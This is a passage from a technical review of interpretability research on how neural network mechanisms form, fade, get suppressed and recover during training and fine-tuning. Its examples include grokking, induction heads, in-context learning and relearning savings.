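Memorising more examples should require larger weights, while a general rule covers new examples without any increase. To test this, the team trained some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on enough data for the trigonometric circuit to produce nearly all the output. For the same output, memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, and generalising networks did not. Results varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks needed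 smaller weights than the generalising ones.

There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted that some networks trained on about that much data would generalise only partly. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, including one that reached 83% test accuracy. Other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. The team speculates that these networks passed through several general circuits, each more efficient than the last. Varma and colleagues also predicted and confirmed that a network could go back to memorising if training continued on too little data.

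The theory doesn't cover every case of grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without some form of regularisation, but other networks have generalised without weight decay, usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself, like weight decay, tends to produce efficient circuits.

### Later tests of weight decay and cleanup

Recent experiments suggest that weight decay is important, within limits. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports a sweep of 7,560 training runs on addition modulo 23, with four outcomes: grokking, lasting memorisation, failure to fit the training data, and forgetting, where a network fitted the training data and then lost the fit. Weight decay was about 0.00003 in the example of lasting memorisation, 0.0001 in the example of grokking and 0.001 in the example of forgetting, but the learning rates also differed. *Probability-Signature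 Dynamics* (2026) also describes weight decay as a threshold for the trigonometric structure to form.

The amount of data matters even more for timing. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, compared 384 configurations and found that the time to generalise scaled approximately as

$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\,D^{-2.04}\,\eta^{-0.50}\,\lambda^{-0.64},$$

where $H$ is the width, $D$ the amount of data, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Doubling the data makes generalisation about four times as fast, while doubling the width makes it only 1.2 times as fast. The fit explains 73% of the variance, so individual runs can differ considerably from the formula.

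*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) questions whether cleanup is a separate last phase. It reports that the circuit became concentrated during the delay before generalisation, while the generalising computation was developing. This doesn't directly contradict Nanda and colleagues, who measured how few frequencies the weights use and saw the sharpest change during cleanup. A network could first concentrate the computation in fewer neurons and then remove the remaining frequencies.

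In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a larger revision. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 23, using 75% of the pairs, and tracked the frequencies inside each neuron. During memorisation, all of a neuron's frequencies grew, but at different rates. The network fitted its training pairs with what the team calls a "perturbed Fourier solution", which already contained the later structure and a lot of noise. One frequency in each neuron then kept growing while weight decay pruned the others, and the test loss dropped sharply. The weights as a whole were still growing in this stage, so the training loss was still shaping them alongside weight decay. After about 10,000 steps, weight decay became dominant and slowly brought test accuracy close to 100%.

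### Does memorising help or hinder?

Memorisation hides the progress of the general circuit. On an unseen pair, the memorised part of the output is noise, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that this noise badly hampers the general algorithm until cleanup. Even in the finished network, performance improved when Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies, which shows that some of this interference remains.

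Memorisation should also slow the circuit's *growth*, because it leaves little loss for a second solution to reduce, but this is less certain. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data, training and test loss fall together, which shows that a network can learn to add without overfitting first. But more data both makes memorising harder and gives the network more evidence for the general rule, and either could explain the faster learning. Balanced chains leave the same ambiguity, because they both removed the unigram shortcut and strengthened the signal from pairs.

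The method that replaces memorisation may also develop from it. According to He and colleagues, the frequency that ends up dominating a neuron is usually one that started out large and well aligned between the input and output weights, and it is already ahead while the network is memorising. The neurons that take part in memorising go on to do the addition, and only the surplus frequencies within each one disappear. This would make memorisation an early form of the trigonometric solution instead of a separate circuit. It isn't clear how far this holds for the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, which had a larger modulus and a much smaller share of the pairs to learn from.

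## Attention heads that lose their function in language models

Researchers can often write down the few possible solutions to a narrow task before training a network on it, but nobody has a full list of the mechanisms in a language model, which learns many things at once. Researchers therefore follow individual attention heads across checkpoints or test one ability at a time. They have found induction heads that stop contributing to induction, and models that lose the ability to reason about words they have never seen. But they have found no general decline of in-context learning (ICL), which mostly gets stronger during pretraining.

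### Stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text. They divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, the measure of effective complexity that Carroll and colleagues applied to regression. They marked a new stage wherever the coefficient's estimated value levelled off.

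| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and ICL improves |
| after 17,000 | No significant change found |

The model's predictions were closest to simple bigram statistics at the end of the first stage and then moved away from them, so the bigram strategy was also temporary. The team also measured connections between heads, using the overlap between the weights one head uses to write to the residual stream and the weights a later head uses to read from it. The future induction heads began to connect to the future previous-token heads during the second stage, before the induction pattern appeared in their attention. Later those connections strengthened,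 while the induction heads' connections to other first-layer heads weakened.

The weakened connections are the closest thing to a transient circuit in this model, but no ablation shows that they ever affected its output. The complexity estimate also fell during the third stage. Losing an older mechanism could cause such a fall, but Hoogland and colleagues don't explain it or report any head that formed and then vanished. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), a follow-up, estimated the complexity of each head separately in the same kind of model. The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged by head type, which is evidence of specialisation rather than loss of function.

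Hoogland and colleagues did find a loss of ability in a second network, which they trained on linear regression. Late in training, the network kept improving on typical inputs, but its in-context learning got worse on unusually large ones. Over the same period, many weights in its final normalisation layer shrank to zero. Every training sequence used a new task, so the network had no fixed set of tasks to memorise. In-context learning can evidently become narrower without competition from memorised answers.

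### Screening the heads of three larger models

Xu followed the attention heads of three language models: Pythia 1B (trained on 300 billion tokens), OLMo 1B (about 3 trillion), and OLMoE (about 5 trillion). OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, using about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters.

The test consists of 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. Each contains a pair A B and ends with a second A. An induction head should attend from the second A to B. Xu divided each head's attention to B by its average attention to the other positions, and counted the head as part of the induction circuit if the ratio was at least 50. At this sequence length, a head passes if it puts about 16% of its attention on B and spreads the rest evenly. Xu also screened for other patterns, including attention to the first token and attention to an earlier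 copy of the current token, which identifies duplicate-token heads.

To compare the early circuit $E$ with the final circuit $F$, Xu used the Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(E,F) = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|E \cup F|}.$$

Suppose five heads pass the screen early in training, three pass at the end, and two pass both times. Six different heads have passed at least once, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33.

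The overlap between the first circuit and the last was 0.33 in Pythia, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu moved the threshold from 30 to 100. A low overlap can result from added heads as well as lost ones. OLMo's circuit began with one head and gained two without losing any, which gives an overlap of 1/3. The evidence for lost heads therefore comes only from Pythia and OLMoE.

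| Model | Head | Ratio when the circuit formed | Ratio at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | layer 4, head 4 | 172 | 182 |
| Pythia 1B | layer 5, head 7 | 164 | about 50 |
| Pythia 1B | layer 7, head 0 | below threshold | 113 |
| OLMo 1B | layer 12, head 8 | 1 | 56 |
| OLMoE | layer 7, head 15 | 165 | 3 |
| OLMoE | layer 6, head 1 | 156 | 1 |
| OLMoE | layer 9, head 8 | 25 | 165 |

The two strongest early heads in OLMoE lost the induction pattern almost completely, so small fluctuations around the threshold don't fully explain the turnover there. The layer 5 head in Pythia is a less clear case because it ended up right at the threshold.

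### Where the fading heads go

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it can't attend to nothing. Many heads in trained language models, called attention sinks, put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. By the end of training, sinks made up 58% of the heads in Pythia, 81% in OLMo and 76% in OLMoE. In OLMo, their share jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. In both OLMo and OLMoE, it took more than ten times as many tokens for half the heads to become sinks as for the induction circuit to form. Xu found no head that stopped being a sink.

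All three fading heads in Pythia became sinks. In OLMoE, the two strongest fading heads became duplicate-token heads, and a weaker one became a sink. To see whether these heads still mattered, Xu removed them and measured how often the model predicted B on the synthetic test. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads removed | When the circuit formed | At the end |
|---|---|---|
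| Pythia: the three fading heads (now sinks) | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: the final induction circuit | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: the fading heads as a group | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: layer 6, head 1 (now duplicate-token) | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: layer 10, head 2 (now a sink) | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: layer 3, head 15 (always duplicate-token) | – | −3.2 |

The Pythia result is good evidence of real transience. The three heads had a causal effect early in training, and by the end removing them made no more difference than removing random heads from the same layers. Head 1 in layer 6 of OLMoE had lost the induction pattern just as thoroughly, but the model still depended on it. If Xu had relied on attention patterns alone, both cases would have looked like lost induction heads.

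Xu's explanation is that finding the earlier A is one step of induction, so a head that switches from attending to B to attending to the earlier A now performs a different step in the same circuit. Head 15 in layer 3 supports this, because it never had the induction pattern and still mattered. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) also supports it, reporting that OLMo-2 models can copy a repeated label from the prompt at every checkpoint studied. Removing 16 duplicate-token heads eliminated the 1-billion-parameter model's preference for the repeated label, even at the first checkpoint. However, the two-head circuit that Elhage and colleagues described works without a duplicate-token head. The ablations show that the heads contribute to induction, but they don't show how, and Xu didn't trace which later heads use their output.

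At the end of training, the models predicted B only about 4–5% of the time, so a loss of three or four points is most of their accuracy. Early in training, removing the fading heads lowered accuracy by more than ten points, so it must have been above 10%. Accuracy on this test therefore at least halved during training, although Xu describes induction as a stable function carried out by changing heads. The models may have learned not to rely on a single repetition among hundreds of unrelated tokens. If so, the turnover could be partly a result of weaker induction on random text.

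Xu also sampled few checkpoints, at most ten per model and only eight for OLMoE. Each model was trained only once, so a second run could lose different heads, or fewer. Induction heads turned into duplicate-token heads only in OLMoE, so it is not yet known whether its mixture-of-experts design contributed to the change.

### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

Testing a head on random tokens also doesn't show everything it can do. A head that attends to the first token in meaningless text might do something useful when the prompt contains a task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied such heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

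If a prompt lists ten pairs such as "hot: cold" and "big: small" and ends with "early:", the model has to infer that the task is to give opposites, because it can't copy "late" from the prompt. Certain attention heads produce an output that encodes the task, which researchers call a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task even on a prompt without useful examples.

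To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with the average. The head's function-vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer,

$$S(a) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a_t\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde p\big),$$

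where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ the right answer and $\bar a_t$ the average output of head $a$ on task $t$. If the probability rises from 5% to 12%, the score is 0.07.

The team followed both kinds of head through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads first had induction scores as high as those of the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. The team found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

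Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that a head learns induction, the simpler mechanism, early in training and abandons it when something better for in-context learning becomes available. This explains why the change goes only one way, but not why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. The second is that the heads carry out both induction and another mechanism, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. This would explain why induction and function-vector scores are correlated across heads. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still badly damages performance, which is hard to explain if the important heads are the ones that combine both mechanisms.

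I would put more weight on the first conjecture if researchers had tested it by preventing induction during training.

Such a test is hard to run. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes an attempt to suppress copying by resetting the weights of induction heads whenever they formed. The model relearned them and ended up with more induction heads than it would have had without the resets. When the researchers also reset the optimiser's record of past gradients for those heads, training got stuck.

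The evidence for the change of role is also uneven. The function-vector score comes from an intervention, but the induction score measures only where a head attends on repeated random tokens, so a lower induction score doesn't prove that the head can no longer copy. Singh and colleagues cite the result as a larger-scale effect that may be related to the head reuse in their two-layer network, but nobody has tested this by swapping weights between Pythia checkpoints.

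Removing function-vector heads sharply reduced few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after a handful of examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed in place. Olsson and colleagues used a different measure, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, that measure depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. A large model could therefore lose some of its induction heads and still learn new tasks from examples.

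The remaining induction heads still have a function. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. Removing the token-level heads led models to paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

### Words the model has never seen

Anand and colleagues found the clearest loss of an in-context ability in language models. Besides the MultiBERT tests with random vectors, they tested real words in the wrong places, as in "The happy is dog". Early in training, the models' internal activations classified a word mainly by its position, and later mainly by its identity. The benefit of context also faded for ordinary sentences, sooner for common words than for rare ones.

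Part of this loss is harmless. If a model has stored the fact that "dog" is usually a noun, it no longer needs to work this out from the sentence. Anand and colleagues found that many kinds of grammatical information moved to earlier layers during training, as the models stored more of it in the token embeddings. Performance suffers only when a token has no useful embedding.

They saw the same loss in Pythia 1.4B, which generates text, using syllogisms of the form

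All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are …

The test compares the probabilities of Z, the right answer, and Y. When X, Y and Z were ordinary letters, the model's accuracy became nearly perfect. When a random vector replaced X, accuracy rose early in training and then fell below chance. The conclusion doesn't depend on what X means, so a model that followed only the form of the argument would still have answered correctly.

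The circuit for syllogisms still worked for letters, so this doesn't show that it disappeared. More likely, the model came to depend on trained embeddings. In the team's synthetic task, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives formed separate clusters during training, far from their random starting vectors. The networks lost the ability to handle random vectors at about the time these clusters appeared. The surviving circuit may be unable to process unfamiliar inputs, but the team didn't run ablations on the language models to find out.

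Their remedy is active forgetting, a method from earlier work on multilingual models that resets all the embeddings at regular intervals during training, so that the network keeps encountering unfamiliar ones. In the synthetic task, this preserved the network's ability to handle new tokens but stopped it from storing anything about familiar ones. When the team reset the embeddings only early in training, which they call temporary forgetting, the network stored information about the common words and used context for the rare and new ones.

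Anand and colleagues also adapted the method to a finished model, GPT-2 large. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, replacing about 10% of the tokens at each step with random vectors and restoring the original embeddings afterwards. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with ordinary letters fell from 93.3% to 92.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text left accuracy on unseen tokens well below chance. The effect is large, but it was measured on a single simple task, and the team hasn't tried the resets in large-scale pretraining.

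### Does long pretraining weaken in-context learning?

Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy in Pythia began to rise when induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually until the end of training. If language models behaved like the Omniglot networks, it should have peaked and then declined.

Pythia's 300 billion training tokens are few by current standards, but models trained for longer also mostly improve. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply definitions given in the prompt or copy the most similar example. A prompt might say that the ending "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many, and give "zud-or-um" as the word for one big "zud". The model must then give the word for many big "wugs". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

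In OLMo-2-7B, the copied example at first influenced the answer more than the word "many" in the question did. This reversed between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens. Accuracy on a four-way choice rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write the right form without options only at about 3.6 trillion. The model replaced a shortcut with a better use of the context, as networks trained on Markov chains do when they move from counting states to counting pairs.

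Yang and colleagues examined 16 other series of checkpoints. Four ended with accuracy above their criterion, one was a partial success, and eleven stayed below. Most of those eleven never learned to apply the definitions, rather than learning and then forgetting. However, in OLMo-2-13B the question gained control early and then briefly lost it, and in an older OLMo model control switched back and forth several times.

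*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports similar results for OLMo-2. OLMo-2 could copy a repeated label from the first checkpoint to the last. A harder task required picking the right label among several that each appeared only once. The 7-billion-parameter model could do this by 630 billion training tokens and still could at 3.9 trillion, while the 1-billion-parameter model never learned it.

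The strongest evidence of repeated loss comes from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested checkpoints of the OLMo 3 and Apertus models. In one test, the prompt contains simple arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem that breaks the pattern. For example, after 8 − 7, 1 + 1 and 192 − 189, the model has to answer 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but continuing the sequence gives 4. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

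Another test reverses the labels in the prompt, so that positive film reviews are labelled negative. In the similar swapped-label test, the Omniglot networks moved from using the context to using stored labels. The language models instead alternated during training between following the prompt and following the usual meaning of the labels. Larger models followed the prompt more often. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout, so someone who tracked only those would have missed the swings.

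Wen and colleagues checked several ways the swings could be an artefact. The swings appeared in the probabilities of the answers as well as in accuracy. A single extra training step hardly changed the results, even with a large learning rate, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. But a checkpoint that did well on one dataset often did badly on another, and even for two sets of film reviews with reversed labels, the correlation was only 0.43. The model therefore doesn't switch as a whole from one way of working to another.

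The team suggests that general circuits compete with shallower ones for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which prevail. In a preliminary experiment, they continued training an intermediate checkpoint on text from the original run that had favoured either the general answer or the pattern. Each selection stabilised the intended behaviour, while the swings continued with randomly chosen text. This is evidence that the data matters, but not specifically that circuits compete for limited capacity, because the team didn't look for the competing circuits inside the model.

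The quick recovery suggests that the ability to do the sums was suppressed rather than erased, but timing alone can't settle this. The checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart, and OLMo 1B first formed its induction circuit in roughly that many, so the model may have had time to relearn the sums. Ablating the same heads at all three checkpoints would show whether the model returned to its old circuit or built a new one.

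*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) reports what looks more like a lasting decline, though a slight one. As Qwen2.5-7B trained on longer texts, its scores on long inputs rose quickly, peaked, slipped a little and then levelled off. Most of the test tasks involve finding information in a long text, not learning a new task from examples.

None of these studies found a full-scale language model that steadily lost ICL in general during ordinary pretraining. Theories developed on small networks suggest a reason, which is that ICL fades when answers stored in the weights work at least as well. Stored answers were sufficient for the whole Omniglot task, but much of what a language model needs from its context, such as the name of a character in a new story, appears only in that text, so the weights can't supply it. Anand and colleagues did see the use of context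 decline where the weights can supply the answer, as with the part of speech of a common word.

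## Whether lost structure returns under fine-tuning

OLMo 3 lost its ability to do arithmetic and quickly regained it, and it may have returned to an old circuit or built a new one. To tell such cases apart, researchers can further train a network that has lost an ability and measure whether and how fast the ability returns. In the main experiments of this kind, researchers caused the loss themselves by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on different data.

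How much of the old structure a network keeps probably depends on how it lost the ability. In ordinary training, a new mechanism can take over while the data stay the same, and it may reuse parts of the old one, as context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) did in the two-layer Omniglot network. Fine-tuning on narrower data suppresses behaviour that the data no longer require, without necessarily repurposing its components. Fine-tuning on wrong answers can damage a mechanism, because changing what the mechanism does lowers the loss.

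### Savings and the choice of baseline

The standard measure comes from research on human memory. As *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) explains, savings are faster reacquisition after apparent forgetting, and they can reveal a memory that tests of recall miss. As a fraction, they are

$$S = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{relearn}}}{T_{\text{scratch}}},$$

where each $T$ is the number of training steps needed to reach the same score. If a network first learns a task in 1,000 steps and later relearns it in 200, its savings are 0.8. Savings of zero mean that relearning was no faster than learning, and negative savings mean that it was slower.

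High savings don't show that the whole old circuit survived. In-context learning (ICL) also formed quickly when Singh and colleagues trained a new first layer beneath a finished second layer. Earlier training also leaves a network with features that help with many tasks, including ones it has never seen. A random network has no such features, so almost any trained network will learn faster than one.

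A better baseline than a random network is one that had a similar amount of training but never had the ability. Studies use different baselines, and *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings* lists several, including the learner's own earlier progress and models that never saw the material. *Lost but not erased* (2026) is a well-controlled test. Its speech models learned German, switched to another language, and then relearned German. They reached 70% accuracy in 12.8% fewer steps than a control model that had switched from a third language (savings of 0.128). The advantage disappeared when the researchers cut out the earliest layers, so the trace was probably in those layers. The effect is small, but much easier to interpret than a large advantage over a random network.

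### A grammar with deleted rules

Luo and colleagues used an artificial grammar so that they would know exactly which rules a network had stopped using. Each sequence begins as one symbol, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of these expands into another pair, and after four rounds the sequence has 16 tokens. The main experiment uses 24 symbols, each with six interchangeable expansions at every level. No two symbols can expand into the same pair, so the team can work out which rules produced any valid sequence.

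Transformers with 12.6 million parameters were trained for a million steps on a grammar in which every symbol had six expansions. Three expansions of each symbol were then deleted, and training continued on the reduced grammar for up to 10 million steps. The networks stopped using the deleted rules in their output long before their internal representations of those rules broke down.

The networks could also still use deleted rules in their input, although they no longer produced them. When the earlier part of a sequence contained deleted rules, the networks predicted a permitted continuation almost as well as possible. In another test, the network completed sequences whose first half was written partly with deleted rules. The half it wrote contained almost only permitted rules and usually fitted the first. Much later in fine-tuning, the network began to write second halves that didn't fit,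 but almost only when the first half contained deleted rules, which by then it could no longer use.

Suppression began with the lowest-level rules, which govern neighbouring tokens, and reached the top level last. The time to suppress a level grew roughly as $k^{\ell/2}$, where $\ell$ is the level and $k$ is the number of expansions kept. With three expansions kept, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below. Luo and colleagues connect this to the size of the first fine-tuning gradient, which is smaller for higher levels because a high-level rule has less influence on any single token. Their argument strictly covers only the lowest level. A simplified version of the network with fixed features matched the timing at that level but was too slow at the higher ones.

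### Why erasure takes longer than suppression

The team proposes that a steady push causes suppression, whereas erasure comes from accumulated noise. The optimiser they used, Adam, rescales its updates so that each weight moves by about the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, however large or small the gradient is. If all the steps go in the same direction, a weight has moved about $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. If the directions are random, the steps partly cancel and the weight has moved only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. To move a distance $D$ therefore takes

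$$t_{\text{push}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2.$$

Halving the learning rate should double the time to suppression and quadruple the time to erasure. Luo and colleagues tested three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The networks' output curves lined up when they rescaled time by $\eta$, and the internal-representation curves lined up with $\eta^2$.

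To test whether the erasure was instead a delayed effect of training that kept suppressing the deleted rules, the team changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose score was already far below the highest. The deleted rules then stopped becoming rarer, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. This is strong evidence that noise caused the erasure, at least in these networks.

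The drift also depends on regularisation. Adding a pull towards the pretrained weights made the representations last longer, and a strong enough pull preserved them for the whole run. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With $\eta$ at 0.0001 and $\lambda$ at 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. When this time was shorter than the time noise needed to destroy the representations, weight decay destroyed them sooner. Neither kind of regularisation changed how quickly suppression happened.

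### Relearning the deleted rules

Luo and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned networks on the full grammar again. They had deleted half of that grammar's rules, so a fully recovered network uses deleted rules half the time. They counted the steps until the share of deleted rules in use reached 45%, and compared that count with the one for the same network trained from random weights.

| Level of the rules | Retraining begins after suppression, before erasure | Retraining begins after erasure |
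|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | slower than from scratch | slower than from scratch |
| 2 and 3 | faster than from scratch | slower than from scratch |
| 4 (top) | faster, by the largest factor | still faster than from scratch |

The lowest-level rules have negative savings, meaning the fine-tuned network relearns them more slowly than a random network learns them, even while it still represents them well. The random network needs very few steps because it only has to learn which tokens can be adjacent. The fine-tuned network first has to undo its suppression of the rules, so slow relearning does not prove that they were erased.

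Relearning times at every level also began to rise while a probe could still decode the deleted rules almost perfectly. Continued fine-tuning had made those rules less and less probable, so relearning had to reverse more suppression. A drop in savings can therefore reflect deeper suppression, fading structure, or both.

The positive savings are also ambiguous, because a random network has to learn the whole grammar, including the rules that the fine-tuned network never stopped using. Top-level rules depend on all the levels below, which could explain why they had the largest advantage and kept some of it to the end. A network trained on the reduced grammar from the start would be a fairer comparison. The relearning results also come from a single random seed.

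### A language the model stopped writing

Luo and colleagues included a control of this kind in a second experiment, on ordinary text. They trained a transformer with 34 million parameters on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, and then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, it had almost stopped writing French. After about 100 steps, its internal activations also began to lose the difference between coherent French sentences and the same sentences with their words shuffled.

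The team then resumed bilingual training from several points. A model that had spent 100 steps on English alone recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, recovery was almost as slow as learning French was for a model that had only ever seen English.

The English-only model still learned French considerably faster than a random network did. Most of the advantage that the models fine-tuned for longest had over a random network came from knowing English, so comparing them only with a random network would overstate how much French they had kept. The comparison with the English-only model suggests that they kept little specifically French structure that could speed up relearning.

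French was also lost far sooner than the deleted grammar rules, so the interval in which an ability is hidden but intact can be short. When the team replaced French with Turkish, output again changed before representations. In two larger code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they found this order only in some cases. The delay between suppression and erasure may therefore be harder to find in practical fine-tuning than in a controlled grammar.

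### Facts that return without retraining

Fine-tuning can also hide knowledge and then reveal it again, with no retraining on the old material. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained an eight-layer transformer on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves, using one half for the 2,000 people in group A and the other for the 2,000 in group B. They then fine-tuned the network only on 500 new people.

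When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly. When all the new answers came from group B's half, recall of group B's facts stayed fairly high, but recall of group A's facts fell sharply, partly recovered, and then declined again. In a version of the network with MLPs, recall for group A fell to 53%, returned to 93%, and later dropped to about 75%.

The collapse happens because the network represents all questions about an attribute in a partly similar way. An update that teaches it a new person's birthplace also shifts its representations of everyone else's. The new answers all lie in one half of the cities, so the updates all favour that half. Suppose a person in group A was born in Boston, and the network gives Boston a score of 10, the next city in the same half 6, and the best city in the other half 7. If the shift adds 4 to every city in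 the other half, the best of them now scores 11 and the network answers wrongly, even though Boston is still well ahead within its own half.

The team found this pattern in the original network, which had no MLPs. At the lowest point it recalled only 12% of group A's facts, but for 86% of them the right answer still ranked first within its half. They divided the change in each old fact's scores into two parts,

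$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t),$$

where $c(t)$ is the average change over all of group A's facts about the same attribute, and $v_a(t)$ is what remains for the individual fact $a$. Subtracting $c(t)$ removed the collapse entirely and left only a slow decline. The shared shift had blocked access to the facts, while the individual changes were gradually eroding them.

Palit and colleagues trace the recovery to normalisation, which rescales each internal vector to a fixed length before the network computes its output. As the shared part of the vector grows, the part that identifies a particular person shrinks. This does little harm while the network is still wrong about the new people. Once it has learned their individual answers, the shared part starts to obscure those too, so training reduces the shared part for old and new facts alike. In a simplified model without normalisation, the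 collapse was permanent because nothing reversed the individual changes and they kept accumulating.

The team also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, which recalled 87% of a set of 422 real facts before fine-tuning. They then removed the largest direction from the change in each weight matrix. That direction accounted for only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change.

| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the removal | New facts recalled before the removal |
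|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Real products and their makers | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% |
| Real products and their makers | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% |

Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The edit didn't use the old facts, so it can't have retaught the model those facts. This makes it better evidence that they survived than fast relearning is. The edit also reduced recall of the invented people at step 400 from 90% to 40%, but it did more than return the model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning. When both models recalled 34% of the new product facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%.

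Only the model trained on invented people recovered without the edit. The team suggests that with real products, the shared shift stayed useful because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of company that makes it, so training did not remove the shift. But the two sets of facts differ in other ways, and this is one model. A similar shift might explain how OLMo 3 lost its ability to do arithmetic and regained it so quickly, but no one has looked for one there.

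### A damaged circuit in GPT-2

The experiments on grammar, language and facts measured what a network retained. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, instead followed the individual heads of a known circuit in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. Given "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", the model should answer "Rebecca". Earlier research had traced this ability to a circuit in which some heads detect that "Mark" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name.

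The team fine-tuned the model on 6,360 sentences with wrong endings. In one version, the last word was the repeated name, "Mark". Before fine-tuning, the right name scored 3.55 higher than the repeated one on average, and after five passes through the data it scored 11.06 lower. One of the main name movers, head 9 in layer 9, promoted "Mark" and suppressed the right name, "Rebecca", after fine-tuning. In the other version, the last word was a name that didn't appear in the sentence. After three passes, the name movers could no longer copy the right name, but the model's behaviour was only partly damaged. In the team's example, the right name still scored slightly higher than several unrelated names.

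The team then retrained the damaged models on correct sentences. Performance returned, and the original heads went back to their roles, some of them stronger than before. The circuits found in the two repaired models accounted for 95% and 96% of performance on the task. The team saw the same pattern of damage and repair in another known circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year.

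Chhabra and colleagues report that recovery took very few passes through the data, but they give no baseline for learning the task in a model without the circuit, so we can't calculate how much faster relearning was. Quick recovery is unsurprising because training on correct sentences also greatly strengthens this circuit in an undamaged model, where three passes raised the score gap from 3.55 to 11.56.

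The same heads returned, which is more informative than how fast they did. Different heads can perform the same task. When Singh and colleagues disabled the previous-token heads in their two-layer network from the start of training, other heads took over the role. The original heads in GPT-2 probably resumed their old roles because the damaged weights still favoured them. Much of the circuit probably also survived the damage. After training on the repeated name, the name mover in layer 9 still promoted a name from the sentence, though the wrong one, so retraining may have needed to redirect the heads more than rebuild them.

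### Going back to memorisation

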